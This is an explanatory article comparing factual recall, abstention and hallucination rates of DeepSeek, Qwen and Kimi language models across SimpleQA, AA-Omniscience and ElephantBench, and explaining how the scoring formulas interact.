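# Factual recall, abstention and calibration in DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models

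## What the tests measure: knowing, guessing and judging one's own knowledge

A large language model stores facts from its training text in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers test this knowledge with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without search or documents. Each reply is right, wrong, or an abstention, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know. The usual term for a wrong answer presented as fact is "hallucination".

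DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are families of language models from Chinese developers. Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. On closed-book tests, they often answer wrongly where some other models abstain. They may know less, or they may know about as much but guess more or be worse at telling what they know from what they don't. The published scores mix these possibilities so much that two scores from the same test can rank the same two models in opposite order.

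### The three families

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou. Its early general-purpose models had 7 and 67 billion parameters. R1, from 2025, is a reasoning model, which means it writes out long working before it answers. Several published tests include its May 2025 revision, R1 (0528). The model card *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists the later V3.2 at 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). This design, in which a model uses only a small share of its parameters at each step, is called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek published a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and V4-Flash about 284 billion (13 billion active). All of these models have public weights. V4's weights carry the permissive MIT licence, as do those of the August revision, according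 to FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. DeepSeek offers V4 in three reasoning modes, Non-think, Think High and Think Max, so V4 scores should be reported with the mode used.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen models, which come in an unusually wide range of sizes. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested six open-weight Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the closed model Qwen-Max. The Qwen3 series of 2025 includes Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active.

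Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. The tests by He and colleagues include one of its earlier closed models, moonshot-v1-8k. Moonshot began publishing weights for its main line in 2025 with Kimi K2, and the published models include a reasoning version, K2 Thinking. When V4 came out, the latest Kimi model was K2.6, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists it as the second-largest model in its comparison, after V4-Pro.

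### Four tests of closed-book recall

OpenAI's SimpleQA set the pattern for the others. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human annotators wrote the questions and linked each to a supporting page. A second annotator then answered without seeing the first answer, and a question stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed. Each answer had to be one that would not change over time and that a person could find by the end of 2023.

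The questions also had to be hard. While writing each question, annotators looked at four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one reply was wrong. SimpleQA therefore consists of questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and is far from representative of what people ask. A third annotator later answered 1,000 of the questions, and from the disagreements Wei and colleagues estimate that around 3% of the benchmark has a faulty question or answer.

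A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. A reply that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also incorrect, even though the addition is hedged. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on two. They print the grader's instructions and a prompt that asks for confidence, but no instruction telling a model it may decline to answer, so an abstention on SimpleQA mostly reflects the model's default behavior.

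In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google found that the question set over-represented some topics, with 119 of its 4,326 questions concerning the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000. They first dropped questions that shared a source page (leaving 3,095) and near-duplicates (2,664). They then removed questions whose sources were on sites that restrict AI companies' crawlers (1,855), thinned out the over-represented topics and answer types (1,218), and corrected or discarded questions with conflicting sources (1,073). Finally, they kept the hardest 1,000. At several of these steps they preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This filter used no Chinese models, so any bias it introduced is against those three models and their close relatives.

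Haas and colleagues also changed the grading. Numerical answers now have an acceptable range. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282. The old grader marked 8,333 as wrong, while the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. A reply that lists several answers without settling on one was incorrect under the original instructions but now counts as not attempted. The same reply can therefore count as a hallucination on SimpleQA and an abstention on SimpleQA Verified.

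Chinese SimpleQA uses the same format in Chinese. It was built at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group, so this benchmark, too, comes from the company that develops Qwen. He et al. started from texts such as Wikipedia articles and had a language model generate about 10,000 question-answer pairs. They discarded any question that four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus) all answered correctly, which left roughly 6,310. Automatic checks against written criteria and search results removed another 2,840. Two human annotators then researched each remaining question separately, with at least two supporting links each, and a third settled disagreements. About 3,000 questions remained, in six subject areas and 99 subtopics. Only 323 of them are about Chinese culture. The rest cover the humanities, natural science, engineering, society, and life and art, so the benchmark tests recall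 in Chinese more than knowledge of China. Grading uses SimpleQA's three labels.

AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, departs furthest from the model. It was designed to test professional knowledge instead of trivia (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative publications and rewrote or dropped those that were vague or depended on one particular source. For example, "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" makes sense only to someone with the right page open, so the agent rewrote it to ask which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop.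 Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. The questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

Unlike SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience explicitly tells the model that it may decline. The system prompt names the topic and asks for only the answer. It instructs the model to say so if it doesn't know the answer or would need tools or more context to find it, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A model that guesses is disobeying this instruction, so its guesses are more informative than guesses on SimpleQA.

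Jackson and colleagues label each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Suppose a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The answer "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not at the level of detail requested, while "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it cannot be certain without a reliable table, the answer is labelled not attempted. The same label applies when a model admits it doesn't know a name and then suggests two possibilities. They chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because its labels agreed with human grading better than those of the alternatives they tried. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a 3,000-question version, v1.1, whose scores are not directly comparable with the original's, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

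### The scores and how they relate

Let N be the number of questions, c the correct answers, i the incorrect ones, p the partial answers and a the abstentions. On the three SimpleQA tests, p is zero.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (A) | c / N |
| Attempt rate | (c + p + i) / N |
| Accuracy when attempted | c / (c + p + i) |
| Hallucination rate (H) | i / (p + i + a) |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N |

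The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those where it abstained or gave a partial answer. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, a rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of the model's answers are false, or that it answered 80% of the questions wrongly. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), mentioned only wrong answers and abstentions in the denominator, but the formula of Jackson and colleagues and the current definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also include partial answers. The net score, which Artificial Analysis earlier called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equal in number.

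Accuracy and the hallucination rate together fix the net score. Since H = i / (N − c), the number of wrong answers is H × (N − c). Dividing by N gives the share of all questions answered wrongly:

$$\frac{i}{N} = H(1 - A)$$

Subtract that from the accuracy and the result, as a fraction, is

$$\text{net score} = A - H(1 - A).$$

The equation is easiest to read if every question is treated as right, wrong or declined, but it also holds with partial answers, because the denominator of H already includes them. Partial answers matter only when trying to work out the share of abstentions, because the remaining share, (1 − H)(1 − A), contains both. If both published figures are rounded to whole percentages, a net score calculated from them can be off by about a point.

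The scores also imply different thresholds for how sure a model should be before it guesses. Under plain accuracy, any guess is worth making because a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention. The net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Wei and colleagues had proposed the general scheme, with a freely chosen penalty of w points for a wrong answer. The break-even chance is then w / (1 + w) (calculated), or 90% for a penalty of nine.

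SimpleQA's usual headline figure, the F-score, penalizes guessing much less. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when attempted, F = 2c / (2c + 2i + a). Wei and colleagues concede that it encourages a model to guess whenever the model is at least 50% sure. The formula implies an even lower threshold, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score (calculated). A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right.

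Answering a question instead of declining it never improves a model's hallucination rate. A wrong answer adds to the numerator, and a right answer shrinks the denominator, which also raises the rate if the model has made at least one mistake. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. The lowest attempt rate among those 36 was 42%.

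### An invented example

Suppose two models take the same 1,000-question test. Model X can recall more facts than Model Y and answers every question, while Y often declines to answer. The third row shows a later version of Y. All the figures are invented, and there are no partial answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Accuracy | Attempt rate | Accuracy when attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
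|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 400 | 600 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% | −20 |
| Y | 250 | 150 | 600 | 25% | 40% | 62.5% | 20% | +10 |
| Y, later version | 400 | 150 | 450 | 40% | 55% | 72.7% | 25% | +25 |

X is more accurate than the first version of Y, 40% to 25%, but Y's net score is 30 points higher. The formula gives the same net scores: 0.40 − 1.00 × 0.60 = −0.20 for X and 0.25 − 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.10 for Y. X also has the higher F-score, 40% to about 36%. On net score, X ranks higher if a wrong answer loses less than a third of a point, and Y ranks higher if it loses more. Y is therefore the better choice for questions such as drug doses, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

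X's hallucination rate of 100% doesn't measure how much it knows. Any model that never abstains and makes at least one mistake has a rate of 100%, whether it answers 5% of the questions correctly or 95%.

Y's accuracy is an imperfect measure of knowledge too, because it counts abstentions as not correct. Y might have answered some of the 600 questions it declined correctly if forced to answer. If it had got a fifth of them right, its accuracy would be 37%, almost level with X's, and most of the apparent gap in knowledge would be due to Y declining more questions.

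The later version of Y correctly answers 150 questions that the earlier one declined. Both versions give 150 wrong answers, and the later one is better by every other measure in the table. Yet its hallucination rate is higher, at 25% rather than 20%, because the denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly, fell from 750 to 600. A headline saying that the new version "hallucinates more" would be true by the definition but would mislead nearly everyone who read it. When a real model's hallucination rate changes, the first figure to work out is H(1 − A), the share of all questions it answered wrongly.

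### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence, and the match is as good at every other level. Wei and colleagues measured this on SimpleQA in two ways. They asked models for a best guess with a percentage confidence. They also asked each question 100 times, with random variation in the replies, and took the share of the most frequent answer as the model's confidence. He and colleagues repeated the first test in Chinese. A common summary figure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each.

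Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count as half). It is 50% for a model whose confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, and 100% for perfect separation.

A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. A model that attaches 40% confidence to every answer and is right 40% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Another model might attach 95% to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one. Its calibration is poor because it is badly overconfident about its mistakes, but its discrimination is perfect, since discarding every answer below 90% would leave only correct ones. A model needs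 discrimination to abstain on the right questions, while calibration determines how far a user can believe a stated percentage.

AA-Omniscience does not measure calibration in the strict sense, because it records only whether a model answers or abstains, not how confident it is. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a measure of "knowledge calibration" and credit models with low hallucination rates with better calibration. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, the scores show only whether its confidence on each question was above or below that threshold, not the value of either. Post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main text corpus, can move the threshold without changing what the model knows, as can the wording of the prompt.

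A model can lower its hallucination rate without any self-knowledge. Suppose model X declines 800 of its 1,000 questions at random. On average it will get 80 right and 120 wrong. Its hallucination rate falls from 100% to 13% and its net score rises from −20 to −4 (both calculated). Its accuracy when attempted stays at 40%, but this shows that the declining was random only if X has also been tested answering every question. The standard scores don't include that second run, and without it, high accuracy when attempted could come from either good discrimination or broad knowledge.

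One model can also have a higher hallucination rate than another without being worse at judging its own knowledge. Suppose two copies of a model have the same confidence in every answer, but one replies whenever it is at least 10% sure and the other only when it is at least 70% sure. Their calibration and discrimination across the full set of questions are identical, but the first copy will give more wrong answers and have a higher hallucination rate.

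## The view that these models know less

The simplest reason for a wrong answer is that the model never learned the right one. On this view, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models make more mistakes than the leading American models mainly because they store fewer facts, or at least fewer of the facts that English-language tests cover. If so, they could give fewer wrong answers by declining more often, but they still couldn't supply the right ones.

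### The first English scores

In December 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compared seven models on the original SimpleQA, none of them a reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024 version) answered 38.2% correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) 28.4% and DeepSeek-V3 24.9%. The older Chinese models scored much lower, with 10.2% for DeepSeek-V2.5, 9.1% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B and 9.0% for DeepSeek-V2. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the only American model of the seven with public weights, scored 17.1%, so even in 2024 the divide was partly between closed and open-weight models.

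DeepSeek attributed V3's place behind GPT-4o and Claude on SimpleQA mainly to design focus and resource allocation, writing that V3 "assigns more training tokens to learn Chinese knowledge". This explanation fits the fact that V3 beat both models on Chinese SimpleQA. But DeepSeek did not test it, for example by training two versions of V3 that differed only in their share of Chinese text. If the explanation is correct, V3 knew less of what SimpleQA covers, but not necessarily less overall.

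The amount of training text can't fully explain differences in factual recall either. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, about a fifth more than V3's 14.8 trillion, yet Qwen2.5-72B scored 16 points lower on SimpleQA (calculated). The most obvious difference between the two models is size, with V3 at 671 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-72B at 72 billion.

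### Why size and training text matter

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. After each prediction, the training process adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Much of any text follows common patterns, such as grammar, which a small model can learn. But a model cannot infer from general patterns that Michio Sugeno won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. It has to store that fact separately, which uses some of its limited capacity. A fact that appears on thousands of web pages causes thousands of these small adjustments, but one that appears on only three pages causes very few, and later training can undo them.

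In a mixture-of-experts model, this capacity should depend more on the total number of parameters than on the number active for any one token, because different parts of the network can store different facts.

The cleanest evidence comes from DeepSeek's V4 models of April 2026. DeepSeek published scores for the base models, which have had no post-training. Each prompt included 25 examples before the question for SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric, and five for TriviaQA.

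| Base model | Total parameters | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 28.3% | 27.1% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 30.1% | 33.9% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 55.2% | 62.6% | 85.6% |

V4-Flash and V4-Pro are from the same generation, and DeepSeek trained both on more than 32 trillion tokens. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many parameters and scores 25 points higher on SimpleQA Verified (both calculated). The gap is even larger on FACTS Parametric, another test of recall from memory, but it is less than three points on TriviaQA, an older and much easier set of trivia questions. Size therefore seems to matter most for obscure facts, which would make sense if common facts are repeated often enough for even a smaller model to retain them. The V4 technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), calls the gap between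 Flash and Pro expected because more parameters help a model retain knowledge.

V3.2 has more than twice as many parameters as V4-Flash but scores slightly lower on SimpleQA Verified. V4-Flash was trained on more than twice as much text as V3, which has as many parameters as V3.2, and this probably helped. But DeepSeek also changed the architecture between the two generations, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the additional text.

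In the first AA-Omniscience results (v1, November 2025), Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis found the same relation between size and accuracy across developers. Larger models tended to be more accurate, with Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 (0528) ahead of smaller models. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of any model they tested. They suggested that size might be the reason, as xAI's Elon Musk had just said that Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters. Other closed developers rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot check whether the relation holds for their models, which matter most here.

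Two later results, both on v1, support the same conclusion. In July 2026 DeepSeek updated V4-Flash without changing its size, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy stayed at 37% even though it gave fewer wrong answers. In the same month Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1 trillion for K2.6. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 33% to 46%. The K3 result is weaker evidence about size, because Moonshot presumably changed much else between the two models.

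### DeepSeek V4-Pro against its rivals

By 2026 the simple version of the view, that Chinese models recall less than American ones, no longer matched the scores. *DeepSeek-V4* gives these figures for SimpleQA Verified, from tests that DeepSeek ran around the April launch:

| Model | Reasoning setting | Weights | SimpleQA Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | Closed | 75.6% |
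| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Max | Public | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Max | Closed | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | xHigh | Closed | 45.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | Thinking | Public | 38.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Thinking | Public | 36.9% |

V4-Pro scores about 12 points higher than the Anthropic and OpenAI models and about 20 points higher than the next-best open-weight model, GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beats V4-Pro, by 17.7 points (all margins calculated). Kimi K2.6 fits the old pattern better, scoring 9 points below Claude Opus 4.6.

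V4-Pro leads both Claude and GPT-5.4 only in Think Max, its highest reasoning setting, where it scored 57.9%. It scored 45.0% in Non-think mode and 46.2% in Think High, the same as Claude. V4-Flash also improved with more reasoning, scoring 23.1%, 28.9% and 34.1% in the same three modes. Each model has the same parameters in all three modes, so it can't have stored more facts in one than in another. Longer reasoning may help a model recall a fact through related ones, or check several candidate answers against other facts it has stored. It may also lead the model to guess where it would otherwise have declined to answer. DeepSeek published only the share of correct answers, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

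The base models' scores also suggest that accuracy understates what a model has stored. V4-Pro's base model scored 55.2%, ten points more than the finished model in Non-think mode, and V4-Flash's base model scored seven points more than its finished version (both calculated). The base models were tested differently, with 25 examples and a requirement to match the reference answer exactly, so the size of the drop means little. Still, it would be odd for the finished models to have forgotten that much. They probably still stored some of the facts but didn't produce them in their short answers.

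### What a model's refusals hide

Accuracy scores penalize models that often decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 could have scored 46.2% by answering every question and getting about 46% right, or by declining 40% of them and getting 77% of the rest right (calculated, with an invented rate of declining). It would know less than V4-Pro in the first case, but in the second it might well know more, and users could trust its answers far more.

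Accuracy when attempted would distinguish the two cases. It would not show how many of the declined questions the model could have answered, but the attempt rate limits that number. Apart from lucky guesses, the share of questions a model knows the answer to lies between its overall accuracy and that accuracy plus the share it declined.

The published AA-Omniscience v1 figures allow a rough estimate of how often four Chinese models answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score. The last column is an upper limit on abstentions because it also includes partial answers, which count as attempts but whose number Artificial Analysis did not give for these models.

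| Model and test date | Total parameters | Accuracy | Wrong answers (calculated) | Accuracy when attempted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Max, April 2026 | 284 billion | 37% | 60% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.6, reasoning, April 2026 | 1 trillion | 33% | 27% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Max, April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 43% (calculated) | 53% | 45% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 46% | 28% | 62% |

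V4-Pro's accuracy follows from its net score of −10 and its hallucination rate of 94%, both from Artificial Analysis (2026).

K2.6 is the least accurate of the four, although it has more than three times as many parameters as V4-Flash. But it gave neither a wrong nor a fully correct answer to about 40% of the questions, probably mostly because it declined to answer. If it had answered a tenth of those correctly, it would have matched V4-Flash's accuracy, and a quarter would have matched V4-Pro's (both fractions are calculated). A tenth seems quite achievable, but a quarter may not be, since models tend to decline the questions that are hardest for them. So K2.6 probably doesn't know less than V4-Flash, despite its lower accuracy, but it may well know less than V4-Pro.

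V4-Pro's 17.7-point deficit to Gemini 3.1 Pro on SimpleQA Verified must be mostly a real difference in what the two models can recall, rather than a result of V4-Pro declining questions. V4-Pro answered at least 96% of the questions (calculated) in a test whose instructions tell models to decline when unsure. It is unlikely to have declined much more often on SimpleQA Verified, where the original prompt contains no mention of declining. If Gemini declined any questions, the true difference could be larger.

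Net scores can't replace this kind of comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) describes a large gap on AA-Omniscience v1 in April, with V4-Pro at −10 and K2.6 at +6, against +20 for GPT-5.5, +26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and +33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a model can score +33 with any accuracy from 33% to about 66% (calculated). V4-Pro's accuracy of 43% is within that range, so the 43-point gap in net score doesn't establish that Gemini answered more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis did, however, attribute V4-Pro's 11-point gain over V3.2 mainly to higher accuracy.

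### ElephantBench

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced ElephantBench, a newer test that covers facts on which published sources disagree. Most of the team work at Tencent, which also makes Hy3, one of the models tested.

The researchers started from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from a training set, because facts on such pages are less likely to get extra repetition during training. Qwen3.6-27B, a language model, compared pairs of pages and looked for contradictions about the same detail. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote two questions for each of 4,127 contradictions, one naming the subject and the other describing it through clues, for a total of 8,254. An automated agent searched the web for independent support for both answers,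 and human reviewers checked the results. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,094 questions remained.

The tested model sees only the question. It is told to give every value it recalls if it knows that sources disagree, and to say so rather than guess if it doesn't know. Complete recall means that the reply contains both documented answers and nothing that contradicts them. Partial recall means that it contains one of the two. Everything else counts as failed recall, including "I don't know", so the failure rate does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

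GPT-5.6 Sol grades the replies. As a check, three graduate students graded replies from four models. Their labels matched GPT-5.6 Sol's in 90% to 93% of cases, and they ranked the models in the same order. Kimi K3 came first, and none of the four was a DeepSeek or Qwen model.

Pan and colleagues tested 32 models with reasoning switched on, at the high setting where there was a choice. These are their results for the three Chinese families and the leading closed models:

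| Model | Complete recall | Partial recall | Failed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.38% | 45.25% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.37% | 47.44% | 2.19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.18% | 47.17% | 2.65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.63% | 49.36% | 2.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.97% | 52.19% | 2.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.15% | 50.46% | 5.39% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.27% | 59.23% | 8.50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.99% | 64.08% | 3.93% |
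| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.98% | 64.17% | 5.85% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28.24% | 57.22% | 14.53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.02% | 55.94% | 23.03% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.47% | 55.48% | 25.05% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.25% | 46.25% | 41.50% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.69% | 39.03% | 51.28% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.65% | 17.00% | 81.35% |

Kimi K3's first place is hard to reconcile with a general claim that Chinese models know less. K3 is clearly in the top group, but its two-point lead over Gemini could be chance, since the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points (calculated) and the 1,094 questions come from only 402 underlying disagreements. Pan and colleagues count K3 among the open-weight models, though Moonshot had not yet released the weights when it launched the model in July.

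Within the Qwen3.5 family, failed recall falls with every step up in size, from 81% at 2 billion parameters to under 9% at 397 billion. The results also suggest that total parameters matter, not just active ones. Qwen3.5-35B uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 4-billion model has in total, yet it gets both answers more than twice as often. Recall also depends on more than size, since Qwen3.6-27B managed only 10% complete recall, while the older Qwen3.5-27B, which is just as large, managed 19%.

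Pan and colleagues also looked for an effect of repetition. They had no developer's training data, so they counted how many documents in a public web collection supported each answer. When support for the better-documented answer was one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale, failed recall was about 10 points lower. When the less common answer had more support, complete recall was about 15 points higher. These are correlations, and the public collection may differ from what any given model was trained on, but they are what the storage explanation predicts.

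DeepSeek's results are mixed. V4-Pro failed on 3.9% of the questions, fewer than Claude Opus 4.8, so it nearly always recalled at least one documented answer. But when it recalled a correct answer, it gave both documented answers only a third of the time, compared with about half for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

It is unclear how much of that is missing knowledge, because a model can have both dates stored and give only the one it treats as correct. In an example from Pan and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B was asked when Marilyn Monroe died. With reasoning off, it answered 5 August 1962 and added that some biographies suggest 4 August. With reasoning on, it gave only 5 August and denied that reputable sources disagreed. The second date was clearly in its parameters, but reasoning led the model to leave it out. In larger models, reasoning usually had the opposite effect. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete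 recall by 14 points, so with little or no reasoning the model scored about 31% (calculated), roughly V4-Pro's level with reasoning on. Changing the reasoning setting doesn't change which facts a model has stored, so stored facts can't explain the 14-point difference.

Failed recall is less open to this objection, but the best models' rates are all so close to zero that it hardly separates them. Many of the questions are not very obscure, perhaps because both answers needed support from sources such as Wikipedia. ElephantBench is therefore good evidence that the smaller Qwen models know less, and that Qwen3.5-397B probably still trails the leaders. It can't confirm or rule out V4-Pro's large deficit to Gemini on the harder questions of SimpleQA Verified.

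### The gap to the newest closed models

The newest closed models have probably moved further ahead. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1, with 68% at its Max setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66% at Xhigh. Fable 5.1's net score of 46 means that it got 22% of the questions wrong, so up to 76% of its attempts were correct (both percentages are calculated).

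Kimi K3's 46% from July and V4-Pro's 43% from April are v1 scores, so subtracting them from these figures would not give a valid gap. But the change of version probably isn't why the Claude models look better. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to separate models, and most models score lower as a result. K3 and V4-Pro would probably score lower on it too, which would leave them well behind Fable 5.1.

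In the last direct comparison of accuracy, on SimpleQA Verified in April, V4-Pro trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 17.7 points. A substantial knowledge gap between DeepSeek and the best closed model is therefore well supported, although V4-Pro answered more questions correctly than the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the same table. The evidence for Kimi is less consistent. K3 matched the summer's leading closed models on ElephantBench, but that test is too easy for the top models to show that K3 stores as many obscure facts as they do. Qwen3.5-397B failed on ElephantBench about three to four times as often as the best Google and OpenAI models (calculated), and at 397 billion parameters it is much smaller than V4-Pro or K3.

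## The view that these models guess more

On this view, DeepSeek and Qwen models make so many mistakes mainly because they answer nearly every question, including those they are unlikely to get right. A model can decline when it hasn't learned a fact, and the AA-Omniscience prompt instructs it to. Missing knowledge therefore explains why a model doesn't give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of declining. Recent Kimi models fit this view less well because they decline far more often.

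### Hallucination rates at launch

Most of the evidence comes from the reports that Artificial Analysis publishes when a developer releases a model. The launch figures here are all AA-Omniscience v1 results for models with public weights, tested with reasoning switched on.

In April 2026, V4-Pro had a hallucination rate of 94% and V4-Flash 96%, both at the Max setting. *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) takes these rates to mean that when the models don't know an answer, "they nearly always respond anyway". It also reports a higher rate for V4-Pro than for V3.2.

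Qwen3.5-397B had similar results two months earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 88%, an accuracy of 30% and a net score of −32. The model's open-weight predecessor, Qwen3-235B, had scored −48. Artificial Analysis attributed the improvement to better accuracy, since the hallucination rate had barely changed from 90%.

Kimi K2.6, released in the same week as V4, had a rate of only 39%. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) treats this as evidence that the model is better at abstaining when it is uncertain.

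The models are easier to compare once these rates are converted into shares of all questions. For V4-Pro, the launch report gives the net score and the hallucination rate H but not the accuracy A. Rearranging the formula for the net score (as a fraction) gives

$$A = \frac{\text{net score} + H}{1 + H} = \frac{-0.10 + 0.94}{1.94} \approx 0.433.$$

The share of wrong answers is then 0.94 × 0.567, or about 53%, which leaves about 3% for abstentions and partial answers. The same method gives 37% accuracy for V4-Flash, which matches the figure Artificial Analysis (2026) published in July.

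| Model and test date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Max, April 2026 | 43% | 53% | 3% | −10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Max, April 2026 | 37% | 60% | 3% | −23 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning, February 2026 | 30% | 62% | 8% | −32 |
| Kimi K2.6, reasoning, April 2026 | 33% | 26% | 41% | +6 |

The net scores are published figures, as are the accuracies of V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and K2.6. The other shares are calculated. K2.6's share of wrong answers is 26% when calculated from its hallucination rate and 27% when calculated by subtracting its net score from its accuracy, because the published figures are rounded.

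### Three different profiles

Out of every 100 questions, V4-Pro gets about ten more right than K2.6 but also about 27 more wrong, so its net score is 16 points lower. V4-Pro probably still knows more, because K2.6 could match its number of right answers only by getting about a quarter of its declined questions right.

Qwen3.5-397B and K2.6 have nearly the same accuracy, but Qwen gives more than twice as many wrong answers. Qwen answered around 92% of the questions and still got fewer right than K2.6, which answered around 59% (both calculated). Qwen declined or partially answered only the other 8%, so its accuracy could understate its knowledge only on those questions. It therefore appears to guess about as readily as the DeepSeek models but to have less factual knowledge than V4-Pro, and quite possibly less than K2.6.

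The hallucination rate obscures this difference. Qwen gave wrong answers to about nine more questions in every 100 than V4-Pro did, yet its hallucination rate was 88%, compared with V4-Pro's 94%. V4-Pro's rate is higher only because it declined a smaller share of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

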